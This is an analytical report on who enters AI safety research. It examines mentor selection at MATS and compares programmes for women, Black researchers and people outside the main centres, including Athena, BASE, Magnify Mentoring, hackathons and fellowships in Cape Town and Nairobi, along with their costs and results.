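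MATS's stipend and free housing remove much of the financial risk of a fellowship, but fellows still need money for the months before and after it. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists funding and publication record as the biggest obstacles fellows still faced at the end of the programme. Newcomers may also not know they can ask for money. When an introductory alignment course asked participants about their next steps, only 2 of 61 said they would seek funding.

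Until recently, would-be founders also had few places to apply for funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes a field that once depended on a single donor, and in which government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Venture investors have since put about $268 million into safety start-ups. A record number of new organisations followed in 2024, so a founder whom one funder turns down can now try others. There seem to be no data on whether the new funders choose a wider range of founders.

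Location and visas are a good explanation for the scarcity of researchers from Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, but a poor one for the scarcity of women, who live in London and the Bay Area in about the same numbers as men. In one effective altruism survey, men outnumbered women by about two to one across regions, so the Bay Area does not stand out. Family duties could make moving harder for women than for men of the same age, as Short's list suggests, but nobody has measured this among people who considered joining the field.

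### How today's leaders affect who leads next

Founders hire their organisations' first staff and often become mentors. Mentors choose fellows, some of whom found organisations of their own. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was a MATS fellow, became chief executive of Apollo Research and now mentors MATS fellows. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

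MATS also relies on people established in the field to choose its mentors. For winter 2024–25, advisers rated each prospective mentor out of ten. According to *MATS Mentor Selection*, MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 or more and took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to counter possible biases among the advisers. It also accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field. MATS wanted variety in research topics, which a cohort can have even if nearly all its mentors are men.

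A simple model shows how much such a loop could slow change. Suppose that 8% of leaders are women, as among MATS's mentors in winter 2023–24, that 28% of newcomers are women, and that no leader leaves. Let *N* be the number of leaders divided by the number at the start, so that *N* = 2 when the group has doubled. Let *a* be the weight that newcomers' make-up has in the choice of new leaders, while the make-up of existing leaders has the remaining weight, 1 − *a*. Women's share of leaders, in per cent, is then

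28 − 20 × *N*^(−*a*).

If leaders choose without regard to sex, *a* is 1 and each doubling of the number of leaders halves the gap. Women's share rises from 8% to 18% after one doubling and 23% after two. If *a* is ½, because half the time leaders pick people who resemble the existing group, the share rises to 14% after one doubling and 18% after two. The number of people doing technical safety work doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the number of leaders grew as fast, women's share would reach 18% in three years if *a* is 1 and in six if *a* is ½.

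The loop therefore delays change, and prevents it only if *a* is zero, meaning that newcomers' make-up has no influence. The real delay would also include the time newcomers need to become leaders, which may be unusually short in alignment. Mentors judged that 16% of the MATS fellows they evaluated in winter 2023–24 could found a safety organisation within a year. In an older scientific field, few people would be ready to found an organisation so soon after a training programme. Senior posts at large AI companies probably take longer to reach.

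There is little sign so far that mentors favour men when they choose fellows. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, each mentor or group of mentors reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, before MATS centralised the process. Any preference for people like themselves should be easiest to see in those cohorts. Across the two, 7.3% of women and 7.5% of men passed, although MATS used a proxy for passing in both. The group may still reproduce itself at other points, such as who applies, who gets a job afterwards and who finds a co-founder, but there is no comparable public record of these.

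A current gender ratio for MATS's mentors would test the model. The field has grown so much since early 2024 that, if the loop is weak, women's share should already have risen well above 8%.

### Training new founders

MATS opened a track for founders in its autumn 2026 cohort, which started on 28 September. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* justifies the track by saying that there are more promising ideas than people able to manage them, and that money is becoming available faster than organisations can use it. Fellows build and launch something new with weekly guidance from people who have done so before.

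The track could widen the founder pool because it accepts people without a research background, including operators and general managers, and provides some of the help that founders otherwise get from friends. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, one mentor, who co-founded a research non-profit, offers help with strategy, hiring and finding a co-founder. Some fellows will work with Halcyon, which invests in safety organisations and makes grants, to match thousands of people in its records with organisations that might need them.

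Opening the track to managers could also bring in more women. In the 2024 survey of effective altruism, 13% of women and 7.8% of men gave building organisational skills as their main career strategy, while 14% of women and 20.2% of men gave research. If these percentages held for everyone in the survey, women would make up about 39% of those building organisational skills and 21% of those pursuing research. Founders of technical organisations often need research experience as well, so the pool of potential founders for those organisations is probably narrower.

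But some individual mentors set requirements that could narrow the pool again. One asks for a strong record of running AI safety programmes or for impressive experience elsewhere, such as helping a start-up grow as an early employee or spending five years at a top consultancy. These are sensible requirements for a founder, but selecting for such experience also carries over any imbalance in consulting and technology start-ups.

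MATS doesn't publish the demographics of the track's applicants, fellows or mentors. Its analysis of admissions ended with the summer cohort, before the track existed. MATS also hasn't published a gender breakdown for the 10% of its pre-2025 alumni who co-founded safety start-ups that are still active. Those alumni are probably the largest identifiable group of recent founders in the field, and MATS already knows who they are.

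## What do the programmes for women offer?

Athena appears to be the only mentorship programme set up specifically to bring women into technical alignment research. It combines a one-week retreat with about two months of remote mentoring, and its only confirmed round, in early 2024, had 13 fellows. Other schemes for women cover a broader subject or take less time. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute set up paired research projects on AI forecasting in 2023, Magnify Mentoring matches people with career mentors, and Apart Research organised a Women in AI Safety hackathon in 2025. Magnify and the hackathon have each reached hundreds of people, but neither provides months of supervised research.

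### How Athena works

Claire Short, a former MATS fellow who had also worked in operations for another fellowship in Berkeley, announced Athena in November 2023. She invited applications from women and people of other marginalised genders who had some experience of research or of technical work in industry. Applicants could be new to alignment or have a little experience of it, and Short encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply.

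Applicants answered questions online and then had an interview with Short and another AI safety researcher. Some might also speak to a possible mentor. Interviews probably help people whose ability is hard to judge on paper, such as an engineer who has never published. But interviewers' biases can also affect their decisions, and bias is one of the hurdles Short wanted to reduce.

The first round began with a week in Oxford, intended mainly to address isolation and the lack of role models. In her funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, Short hoped that a woman who met many others in the field would think "this could be a place for me". She also planned to have support specialists who fellows could talk to about problems with culture or productivity. A fellow who has had an unwanted advance from a colleague might find it easier to tell a specialist than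 her mentor, whose recommendation she may need.

A women-only group should also make such advances less likely during the programme. But the restriction applied to fellows, and the announcement invited mentors and speakers to apply without mentioning gender. Alignment had so few senior women at the time that finding enough to supervise every fellow would have been hard.

After the retreat, each fellow worked remotely on a research project with a mentor for two months. Short planned a one-hour meeting every week, while Athena's stated requirement on its form for mentors was a conversation every one or two weeks. Mentors were to help fellows improve their research questions and methods, comment on their results, and introduce them to other researchers where useful. The mentorship deals with the lack of experience and contacts that keeps many newcomers of any gender out of the field. Because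 fellows could work from home, it should also have suited people with family duties better than a full-time fellowship in another city.

Everyone also attended weekly research talks. Without them, a fellow who spends two months on one narrow problem can learn little about the rest of the field, and might find at the end that another topic would have suited her better.

Athena offered help with travel to those who could not otherwise attend the retreat, and planned to cover some lodging and computing costs. Neither the announcement nor Short's funding proposals mention a stipend or help with childcare, so fellows apparently had to support themselves, which is easier for someone with savings or an understanding employer.

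Short also planned to help fellows find jobs, grants or places in research groups afterwards, and to keep in touch with them through an alumni page. However, some of the places in research groups could be unpaid, so only people who can afford to work for free could accept them.

### What the first round cost

Short ran Athena's first round with 12 mentors, 13 fellows and two people who joined only for the retreat. According to her second Manifund proposal, more than 25 people took part in the Oxford week, including new speakers each day. Athena had almost one mentor per fellow, so it depends on experienced researchers' time at least as much as MATS did in summer 2026.

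Athena's largest known grant came from Lightspeed Grants, which distributed money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $52,400 for "Short Women in AI Safety", including a first instalment of $30,400. Short had asked for more. Manifund's *Claire Short* records a further $20,000 for the first round.

If Short received all of this and spent it on the first round, the programme cost $72,400, or about $5,600 per fellow. MATS paid each of its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, not counting housing and meals. The Athena figure probably leaves out some costs, because Short's first proposal asked for money to pay people who had already been working on the project for months. It may also leave out mentors' time. Athena does not seem to have published accounts that separate the cost of the retreat from the cost of the mentoring.

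Short wrote that she was responsible for every part of planning and running the first round. This kept the programme cheap but made Athena dependent on her time and her success in raising money.

### Did Athena run again?

Short planned a second round for January or February 2025, with the same structure and the retreat in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. It would cover AI governance as well as technical research. She had no funding for it when she published the proposal. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, later reopened the appeal for donations until 15 October. The appeal raised $8,000, enough for one or two fellows at the first round's cost per person, although Short may have had other donors.

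The next advertised round was in autumn 2025. A listing on an effective altruism website, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, gives a deadline of 25 August and describes a ten-week remote programme with a one-week retreat at a location to be confirmed. Athena's *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women* gives dates of 14 October to 22 December, with the retreat in November. It does not name the year, but the length and season match the 2025 listing. Fellows had to commit at least 20 hours a week, or about 200 hours over the programme.

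The autumn round was probably the second, delayed from the start of the year. The testimonials on Athena's page all come from 2024 fellows and a 2024 mentor, and a round in early 2025 would probably have added some. No published report shows that the autumn round went ahead or how many people joined it.

There is also no public sign of a 2026 round. On the previous year's timetable, applications would have closed in August and the round would start next week. The Foresight Institute's page *Claire Short* still described her as Athena's founder in September 2026, so she may intend to run it again, but the confirmed total remains 13 fellows and two retreat participants.

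### What a week together adds

A fellow who meets her mentor for an hour a week spends eight or nine hours with them over two months. A five-day retreat, at eight hours a day, gives her 40 hours with the whole group. More importantly, she can talk to people she would have no reason to call. Over lunch she might ask a speaker how they got their first grant, or find out that another fellow is stuck on the same problem.

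Video calls are good for discussing a draft or results, since both people know in advance what they need to talk about. They are worse for making new contacts, and a newcomer without a clear question may hesitate to ask a senior researcher for half an hour.

Some evidence from outside alignment suggests that short meetings can help. Isabela Figueira, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, attended a three-day workshop for women in computing run by the Computing Research Association. In the association's *From Grad Cohort for Women to ASSETS* (2025), she credits the workshop with helping her overcome self-doubt and make lasting contacts. She later submitted a study that was nominated for a best paper award. The organisers chose to publish her story, so it doesn't show how attendees usually fare.

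Nobody appears to have compared Athena with an otherwise identical programme that had no retreat. The closest comparison is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which Kairos runs part-time and mainly online. Its mentors and mentees work together for three months, and it is open to people of any gender, so a woman who only wants remote supervision can apply there. Athena adds the retreat and the company of other women. One critic of the studies Short cited in support of women-only teaching said it would have been fair enough to argue simply that some women prefer such programmes.

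Athena's first fellows met in person at the start, so they already knew each other when the remote work began. Under the later timetable, they would have met between the third and seventh weeks. They would have had results to discuss by then, but they would have seen each other only on a screen during the first few weeks, when a beginner may most need encouragement.

### What a retreat costs participants

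Going away for a week is harder for some of the women Athena hopes to help. Someone with a job may have to use a week of annual leave, and a parent needs childcare overnight as well as during the day. Athena's travel aid does not solve either problem. Twenty hours of remote work a week takes more time in total, but a fellow can do much of it in the evenings or while children are at school.

Immigration rules are another obstacle. One reader of Short's announcement would have applied but had almost used up the time they were allowed to spend in Britain that year. The 2025 listing did not say where the November retreat would be, which left little time for anyone who needed to get a visa.

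A residential fellowship is still a much larger burden. Fellows in the autumn 2026 round of MATS, which runs until 4 December, may be away from home for ten weeks instead of one.

Organisers have tried shorter and more local formats. The University of Minnesota runs a programme for researchers who are parents, and CTSI's *Parents Leading Science retreat strengthens connections across cohorts* describes a one-afternoon retreat for them. An event that short suits people who live nearby, but few would travel from overseas for it. AI Safety México held a hackathon in two Mexican cities at once and let others join remotely. This took more organising, but it reached people who could not have attended an event in one city.

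Local sites have a disadvantage for alignment because most experienced researchers live in a few cities and can't travel to every site. A retreat in one place brings newcomers to these researchers, which is probably the best reason to pay for the flights.

### Three other designs

The schemes differ most in how much time they ask for and whether participants do research.

| Scheme | Participants | Length | Time required | Meetings in person |
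|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena, first round | 13 fellows and 2 for the retreat only | One week plus two months | Not stated (at least 20 hours a week in the later round) | One week |
| Epoch AI and Forecasting Research Institute | Not published | Nine weeks | At least 10 hours a week | None |
| Magnify Mentoring | Over 300 in about two years | Six months | A 30–90 minute meeting each month | None required |
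| Women in AI Safety hackathon | Over 350, of all genders | A weekend | Up to the whole weekend | Optional |

### Research in pairs on AI forecasting

In June 2023, two research groups that work on AI forecasting launched a scheme for women, non-binary people and transgender people of all genders. Epoch AI (2023) announced that the scheme would run from 3 July to 1 September. Forecasters try to estimate how quickly AI systems will improve and what those systems will be able to do. Their work is separate from technical alignment, but it informs decisions about which risks are urgent.

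The two organisations supplied three mentors each. Participants were to produce original research in pairs, choosing from projects their mentor offered. Possible topics included how much computing power the large AI companies had, and what makes a task hard to automate. Each participant would meet once a week with the mentor and once a week with the rest of the group.

Pairing participants lets a mentor meet two people at once. It also addresses isolation without a retreat, because nobody works alone. However, a pair may be badly matched, and a nine-week programme leaves little time to fix that.

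The scheme was free and entirely online, and applicants needed no experience but had to be over 21. Participants could ask for a $1,000 stipend. At the minimum of 10 hours a week, this came to about $11 an hour. That is modest pay for research, but it might cover some childcare or lost wages. Athena does not appear to have offered anything similar.

People anywhere in the world could apply, but meetings were to take place between 16:00 and 19:00 British time. Those hours suit Europe, Africa and the Americas, but in Tokyo they run from midnight to three in the morning. A remote programme removes travel costs, though people in distant time zones can still find it hard to take part.

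There seems to be no public count of how many people took part, and no sign that the scheme ran again.

### Magnify Mentoring

Magnify Mentoring began in 2019 as WANBAM (Women and Non-Binary Altruism Mentorship). It served women, non-binary people and transgender people of any gender who were interested in effective altruism, and alignment was only one of many careers they might pursue. Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn, who ran it, also advised the forecasting scheme.

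In a review of its first two years, WANBAM cited a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community as a reason for concentrating on mentoring. The survey found that personal contact was by far the most important factor in keeping people involved, and that it mattered more to women than to men. Women were also twice as likely as men to name a lack of diversity or welcome as a barrier to greater involvement. The survey could not show whether mentoring would remove that barrier.

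Staff match each person with a mentor based on the application, sometimes after a short call. The two meet once, then each fills in a form on whether they are a good fit. If they continue, they talk once a month for six months. Staff check in monthly and provide an optional list of topics, and participants can join an online community and social events. WANBAM also ran training on confidence and negotiation, and referred candidates to employers who wanted to recruit from a more varied group.

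Six meetings of 30 to 90 minutes total three to nine hours. That is enough time to discuss a career decision or prepare for an interview, but not to supervise a research project. The short time commitment also allowed the scheme to grow quickly. By 2021, WANBAM had more than 100 volunteer mentors and had arranged mentoring for over 300 people, about 40% of whom were people of colour. Mentors and mentees lived in more than 30 countries.

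WANBAM reported about $182,000 in funding up to that point. Of this, $100,000 came from a fund for effective altruism projects, probably including the $80,000 grant that Ding, Foster and colleagues (2020) announced. Divided among 300 people, the total is roughly $600 each, about a ninth of Athena's cost per fellow. The two figures are not fully comparable, since WANBAM's mentees got much less supervision and no research training. The $182,000 may include money WANBAM had not yet spent.

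By 2024 Magnify Mentoring had over 500 members in more than 50 countries and was testing whether it could serve other under-represented groups. Giving What We Can's *Magnify Mentoring* says it has since extended mentoring beyond women, non-binary and transgender people. But when it took applications in March 2026, by which time it had more than 250 mentors, it still described its programme as being for those groups. No one has published a count of how many mentees have tried to enter alignment research, so its effect on that field could be anything from negligible to larger than Athena's.

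### A hackathon over a weekend

Apart Research runs AI safety hackathons, short events at which teams build something or answer a question. The one it held for International Women's Day in March 2025 attracted more than 350 participants worldwide, according to *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*, an account by 42AI, which hosted the Paris site. Apart Research has had about 5,000 participants at 45 hackathons, an average of 111, so this one was unusually large.

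Women in Tech Dubai's *Women in AI Safety Hackathon* promised all participants $400 in computing credits and access to mentors online. Teams could work on mechanistic interpretability, public education or the social sciences, and the winner of each category received $600. AISIG hosted a site in the Dutch city of Groningen, where one suggested task was to design a mentorship platform for newcomers to AI safety.

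Participants could join the hackathon from home or at a local site, and they needed no previous experience. Unlike the other schemes, it was open to everyone, although the organisers particularly encouraged women and other under-represented groups. The figure of 350 therefore covers people of any gender, and there seems to be no published breakdown.

The format removes some of the hurdles that stop people from trying research. It takes a weekend and requires no interview, and a participant who dislikes the work has lost very little. At the Paris site, five teams submitted papers on subjects such as bias in CV screening and safeguards for medical chatbots. Most of the Paris participants had never tried to write a research paper before.

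A two-day hackathon is too short for a mentor to learn how someone thinks, or for a team to find out that its first idea was wrong and start again. Anyone who wants to continue needs further support, which Apart Research offers to a small minority. By November 2025, it had taken 105 people into its fellowship and supported 45 in a newer follow-on programme (Apart Research, 2025). Even if all 150 had come through its hackathons, they would be 3% of the people who had attended one.

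## What do the programmes for Black researchers and for people outside the main centres offer?

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) offers remote, part-time training and mentoring to Black researchers worldwide. It asked donors for about $351,000 to launch and reported raising about $15,000 in a year, so its first fellows were probably unpaid. Programmes based outside London and Berkeley usually select participants by location, if they select at all, rather than by race. A fellowship in Cape Town pays for flights and housing, the ILINA Program trains young researchers from across Africa, and hackathon hubs in Mexico and Colombia gave beginners a weekend of research close to home.

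| Programme | Format | Paid to each participant | Cost per participant | Main obstacle addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE fellowship, as planned | Remote, 12 weeks part-time | $4,800 | $11,700 | Lack of mentors and contacts |
| Cape Town fellowship | In person, three months | $9,000, plus housing, meals and travel | $20,500 | American and British visas, pay |
| ILINA fellowship, 2026 | Mostly remote, April to November | $5,000 | Not published | Distance from mentors, some pay |
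| Mérida and Guadalajara hackathon | In person, three days | None | $35 | No local community |
| Bogotá hackathon | In person, three days | None | $104 | No local community |

### BASE's first year

Lawrence Wagner, Abigail Yohannes and Krystal Jackson founded BASE in autumn 2025. Wagner and Yohannes had been research managers at MATS. Jackson is a non-resident fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, where she works on security and risk management for general-purpose AI.

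BASE planned a first cohort of 20 to 40 fellows, who would spend four weeks on training and eight on a research project with a mentor. The training uses existing courses, including those of ARENA and BlueDot Impact, so the new organisation does not have to write its own. Fellows work on alignment, governance or security, so only some of them do technical alignment research.

The fellowship is remote and part-time, so someone in Lagos or Atlanta can take part without getting a visa or leaving a job. BASE also runs a reading group with two sessions a week, one timed for North America and one for West and East Africa.

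*Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship* (Ogar, 2025) describes how BASE selects fellows. Staff review applications and references, then send a coding test to technical applicants and a written task to the others. Applicants who pass apply to specific projects, and mentors choose which of them to accept. As at MATS, people already in the field therefore have a large say in who gets in.

BASE received 1,127 applications in under four weeks, about half as many as MATS received for summer 2026. In a report to donors, Wagner wrote that 345 applicants had become finalists and that 15 mentors were ready to supervise. BASE had planned to send offers by early March, but at the end of March it was still preparing to send out the tests, and the fellowship was due to start in early April. Wagner attributed the delay to the time needed to assess so many people carefully.

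BASE's technical director, Robert Amanfu, taught 20 fellows in the first cohort from the ARENA curriculum, and the cohort may have included additional fellows in governance. BASE had named a shortage of qualified mentors as one of the most likely reasons the project might fail. More than 50 people had applied to mentor by December, but in January Wagner was still asking for people who could supervise projects.

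A second cohort should now be under way. It lasts 13 weeks, from September to December, according to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026). Applications closed on 16 June, before the first cohort was due to finish in July, so BASE had to design the second call without knowing the first cohort's final results.

### What BASE had to cut

The original budget covered six months:

- $155,400 for three full-time staff;
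- $144,000 for stipends;
- $7,000 for software;
- $750 for workspace;
- $43,800 as a reserve.

The stipends would have come to $20 an hour for 30 fellows working 20 hours a week over 12 weeks. MATS's summer 2026 stipend came to about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, plus housing.

The appeal raised $11,025, including $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and sits on BASE's advisory board. According to Wagner's report, he spent $9,000 on his own living costs while he built the programme and selected fellows, and $2,025 on tools such as coding tests and video calls. BASE's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* states that BASE raised about $15,000 over twelve months, including earlier donations from elsewhere. This is about 4% of what it had asked for.

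BASE had planned for a shortfall in which it still raised at least $260,000. In that case, it expected to run the fellowship with perhaps 10 to 15 people, reduce staff hours and delay buying some software. It raised far less but still took at least 20 fellows.

The savings must have come mainly from pay. One person's living costs replaced three salaries, and there is no sign that the fellows received stipends. Wagner's accounts do not include any, and neither cohort's advertised benefits mention one. BASE does not appear to have said whether it paid its fellows. Another donor could have funded stipends separately, but $15,000 would have given 20 people only $750 each even if BASE had spent nothing else.

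Cutting stipends let BASE keep the cohort large, but it also made the fellowship harder to join for some of the people BASE is meant to help. A fellow gives up 240 hours at the planned 20 hours a week, which is easier for someone with a well-paid job and free evenings than for someone who would have to turn down paid work. BASE itself lists financial difficulty among the obstacles its members face. Paying stipends would have limited access too, because all the money BASE raised would have covered a cohort of only about three.

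### BASE's theory of change

BASE's argument starts from gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future through many small changes rather than a single AI takeover. BASE applies this idea to Black people. It argues that if few of them help to develop, test and govern advanced AI, the field will ask a narrower set of questions and recognise fewer risks, and each opportunity they miss will make further opportunities less likely.

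The fellowship is supposed to interrupt this process. Fellows learn the basics, complete a project and meet people who hire. Some then take research or policy jobs, where they influence which dangers the field studies and how it tests for them. A separate research group, also open to other BASE members, is meant to let the most promising fellows continue their research. BASE hopes industry and government contracts will eventually fund the group.

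The early steps are easy to check by following fellows for a few years. The later steps depend on how many fellows enter the field. Twenty new researchers a year could matter in a field with about 600 people doing technical safety work, but only if most of them stay. Junior researchers also usually have little influence over what their employers study.

BASE gives two further reasons that concern the field as a whole. One is that researchers with similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes. The other is that an international treaty on AI would need support from Africa and Latin America, and experts there would help to negotiate it. The treaty argument is plausible for a fellow in Nairobi or São Paulo but much weaker for one in Atlanta or London, and BASE has not published where its fellows live.

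BASE also claims that its money makes an unusually large difference because its fellows would not otherwise work on AI safety. It says that many of the researchers it has found are outside the effective altruism and AI safety network, and that funders such as Coefficient Giving are unlikely to pick them soon because they live too far away. It expects that many would otherwise use their skills to make AI more capable.

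The number of applications gives this some support. BASE publicised the fellowship on LinkedIn, where its announcement had more than 100,000 views, while MATS and ARENA rely partly on forums and job boards close to effective altruism. BASE probably reached many people who had never seen those. But it has not reported how many of its 1,127 applicants had already applied to MATS or a similar programme. Asking about this on the application form would resolve much of the uncertainty.

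Some African organisers have received funding despite their distance from the main centres. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $294,000 for Cecil Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. It also gave AI Safety South Africa $117,000 for general support. Both grants went to organisers who already had ties to effective altruism, so the network may matter more than distance. This fits the first half of BASE's claim better than the second.

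BASE's founders are not outsiders in this sense. Their years at MATS probably helped them find mentors, and their largest donor runs MATS. These connections help them introduce fellows to people who hire, but evidently were not enough to raise a full budget.

### BASE's technical course

In January 2026, while it was still reading applications, BASE began teaching the ARENA curriculum online to 40 members of its Slack community. A later version takes up to 20 people for 12 weeks. Participants work through the exercises on their own and meet online on Sundays to solve problems in pairs.

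BASE's version of the ARENA course suits people who cannot leave a job for five weeks to attend the original in London. One working professional who took part said she had wanted a slower ARENA with experienced teaching assistants.

The slower pace also gives people more time to drop out. BASE considers dropout one of the main risks, along with trouble setting up the software, and plans to reduce it with regular office hours and two teaching assistants. In the summer of 2026, BASE said that Amanfu had taken eight community members through the curriculum. If those eight were among the 40 people who started in January, most of the 40 did not finish, but Amanfu may have taught only some of them.

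From February 2027, BASE plans a 16-week course for another 20 people, with 12 weeks of lessons and four on a final project. Some sessions will take place at weekends at FAR Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. BASE has asked for $50,000 for the two courses together:

- $15,000 for two teaching assistants;
- $11,000 for computing power;
- $8,800 for stipends;
- $8,000 for coordination and technical support;
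- $7,200 for rooms and refreshments.

The computing money comes to $275 for each of the 40 participants and pays for time on rented graphics processors, the chips that run large models. An ordinary laptop is too slow for many of the exercises, which could stop someone halfway through the course, and the money is a cheap way to prevent this.

The in-person sessions are a less obvious use of money because the budget does not include travel, so they will mostly help people who already live near Berkeley. By about the end of September, donors had given roughly $14,000 towards the $50,000. That was more than BASE's entire first appeal had raised.

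### A fellowship in Cape Town

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. AI Safety South Africa organised it with the University of Cape Town and two research organisations based elsewhere. Fellows studied how groups of AI systems behave together and how AI could help people cooperate.

According to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, fellows received $3,000 a month, private accommodation and meals on working days. Fellows also received free flights from anywhere in the world, according to the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025).

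Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives the organisers' estimate of the full cost, about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of this, accommodation 10%, research managers' salaries 9%, travel 5% and computing 2%, or about $400 per fellow, though the company Lambda also donated computing power. MATS spent $15,000 per fellow that summer on stipends alone, so running a fellowship in a cheaper city probably saves a good deal, partly because stipends can be lower.

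One purpose of the fellowship was to offer a place to researchers who struggle to get visas for the United States or Britain. Foreign fellows still needed a visitor visa for South Africa, which the organisers did not sponsor, although they helped with extensions.

More than 1,000 people applied to Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship, and ten got in. When the organisers appealed for money, they could pay for six fellows, which they thought was too few for people to learn much from one another, and they hoped for 12 to 15. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists fellows from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland.

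Only two of those eight countries are in Africa. The organisers had planned for at least 30% of fellows, or three out of ten, to be South African, but they did not reserve places for Africans as a whole. The fellowship is therefore as much a programme for doing research in Africa as a programme for African researchers.

Most of the mentors worked in North America or Europe, at institutions such as Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so fellows presumably met them mainly by video call. Research managers in Cape Town gave day-to-day help with projects and careers. This arrangement may be the most useful idea for other programmes to copy, because a local manager can provide much of the routine support while a distant mentor judges the research.

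The organisers report that fellows finished several projects and presented them to more than 80 guests. Omer Abead, for example, built a test of whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low made a tool for studying whether agents can find out people's views and represent them faithfully in a debate.

Local universities are also starting to hire in this area, and fellows could apply for further posts at the University of Cape Town. Without jobs like these, most people trained by a programme outside the main centres would leave to find work in the field.

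An introductory camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024 led to AI safety groups at two universities, according to its organisers' report on Manifund. A third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions, including Anthropic's fellowship. All of them passed the first screening, and two reached later stages.

PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, plans to run another fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It expects to take about 20 fellows, who will receive the same $3,000 a month, and will provide letters to support visa applications. The fellowship is open to applicants from all countries and aimed at people with doctorates or similar experience, so African researchers may benefit more from having it nearby than from winning places on it.

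### ILINA

Abungu runs the ILINA Program, which has trained students and recent graduates from across Africa since about 2022. In its 2024 call for applications, ILINA offered a 12-week seminar, in person in Nairobi or online. Fellows would then spend about three months on research with a mentor. Topics included technical alignment, AI governance, pandemics and animal welfare.

By 2026 the fellowship had narrowed to AI and global catastrophic risks, with governance and technical tracks. *Junior Research Fellowship* describes weekly seminars from April to June and a project from August to November, mostly online with occasional meetings in person. The technical track requires some programming and quantitative skill.

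The long seminar gives newcomers time to learn about the field before they choose a question, while BASE has to fit this into four weeks. The governance track also uses knowledge that fellows are more likely to have than researchers in Berkeley. For example, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists the topic of how to turn evidence on AI's effects in African countries into advice for their governments.

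ILINA paid each fellow $3,500 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2026. The project period grew from about 12 weeks to about 17, with a minimum of 20 hours a week in both years. At that minimum, pay stayed at roughly $14 or $15 an hour, not counting time in seminars.

ILINA now wants to pay $12,000, in line with other fellowships, and to cover travel to conferences. ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* showed it still $79,950 short of its goal, about enough for the stipends of six or seven fellows. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers the same $12,000 for eight full-time weeks of remote alignment research, a similar number of hours to ILINA's project period, and also pays for computing. A strong applicant in Nairobi who could get into either programme would earn more than twice as much at AE Studio as ILINA currently pays.

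ILINA says its alumni have joined well-known fellowships and governance organisations, including the GovAI research fellowship. It does not say how many did or how many went into technical work.

### Hackathon hubs in Mexico and Bogotá

In June 2026, Apart Research and local groups held the Global South AI Safety Hackathon at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had a weekend to write a short research report, and judges scored 216 reports.

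AI Safety México ran the sites in Mérida and Guadalajara. Of 106 people who registered, 65 took part, three of them online. Most were students or early in their careers, and none had published on AI safety. The two sites cost about $35 per person because universities and a state innovation centre lent rooms for free.

The organisers' three-hour rehearsal on the first day showed that many participants expected to build a product, as at an ordinary hackathon, rather than answer a research question. Mentors could correct this before teams lost much time. One team went on to build a benchmark of alignment failures in Mexican regional Spanish.

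AI Safety México counts 19 projects, although Apart Research's records list only 14 under the two cities. One project ranked in the top fifth of all entries and four in the top half. This is below average, since an average group of 14 to 19 projects would have had three or four in the top fifth and at least seven in the top half. The organisers consider the result notable for beginners, but many participants elsewhere were beginners too. More encouragingly, Apart Research chose one Mexican team, which had studied how a middle-sized country could regulate AI, to continue in its fellowship.

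The Bogotá site did much better in the rankings. Six of its 11 projects reached the top fifth, and it won four of the 13 prizes and honourable mentions. Most of its participants were also new to AI safety research. The site had 179 applicants but only 33 people attended on the first day, so its participants may have been unusually committed.

The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, or $104 per person, because the organisers rented a house where people from other cities could sleep and served seven meals. Neither site's figure includes the organisers' unpaid work. The Mexican team of six spent about three months preparing, while Bogotá's main organiser had six weeks and was also working full-time. Afterwards, participants in Bogotá wanted to carry on with research, but nobody had enough free time to organise it for them.

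## Do the programmes' own results show that they change who enters?

So far, the programmes' results do not show that they change who enters the field. Athena's fellows spoke well of it and some went on to other fellowships, but Athena has not published how many did, or compared its fellows with similar women who did not take part. BASE set clear targets but has reported almost nothing about its progress towards them. Magnify Mentoring counts people who changed their career plans, but not how many moved towards alignment. Even a large effect would be hard to prove with a single cohort of 13 or 20 people.

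### What Athena's first fellows said

Claire Short surveyed Athena's fellows before, during and after the first round, and describes their responses as positive overall. She gave one result in a comment on Manifund. Ten of the 12 people who answered said yes when asked whether Athena "will offer distinctive advantages or methods for entering the alignment field" that fellows could not find elsewhere. One said "to some extent", and one said the programme was good but so were other AI fellowships.

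Because of the question's wording, the answers record what fellows expected rather than what had happened to them. The question also covers whether Athena was unusual, not whether it was decisive. A fellow could truthfully say yes because no other programme offered a week with other women in the field, and still have found the same job without Athena. Fellows who have just received free mentoring may also answer generously when the organiser asks how it went.

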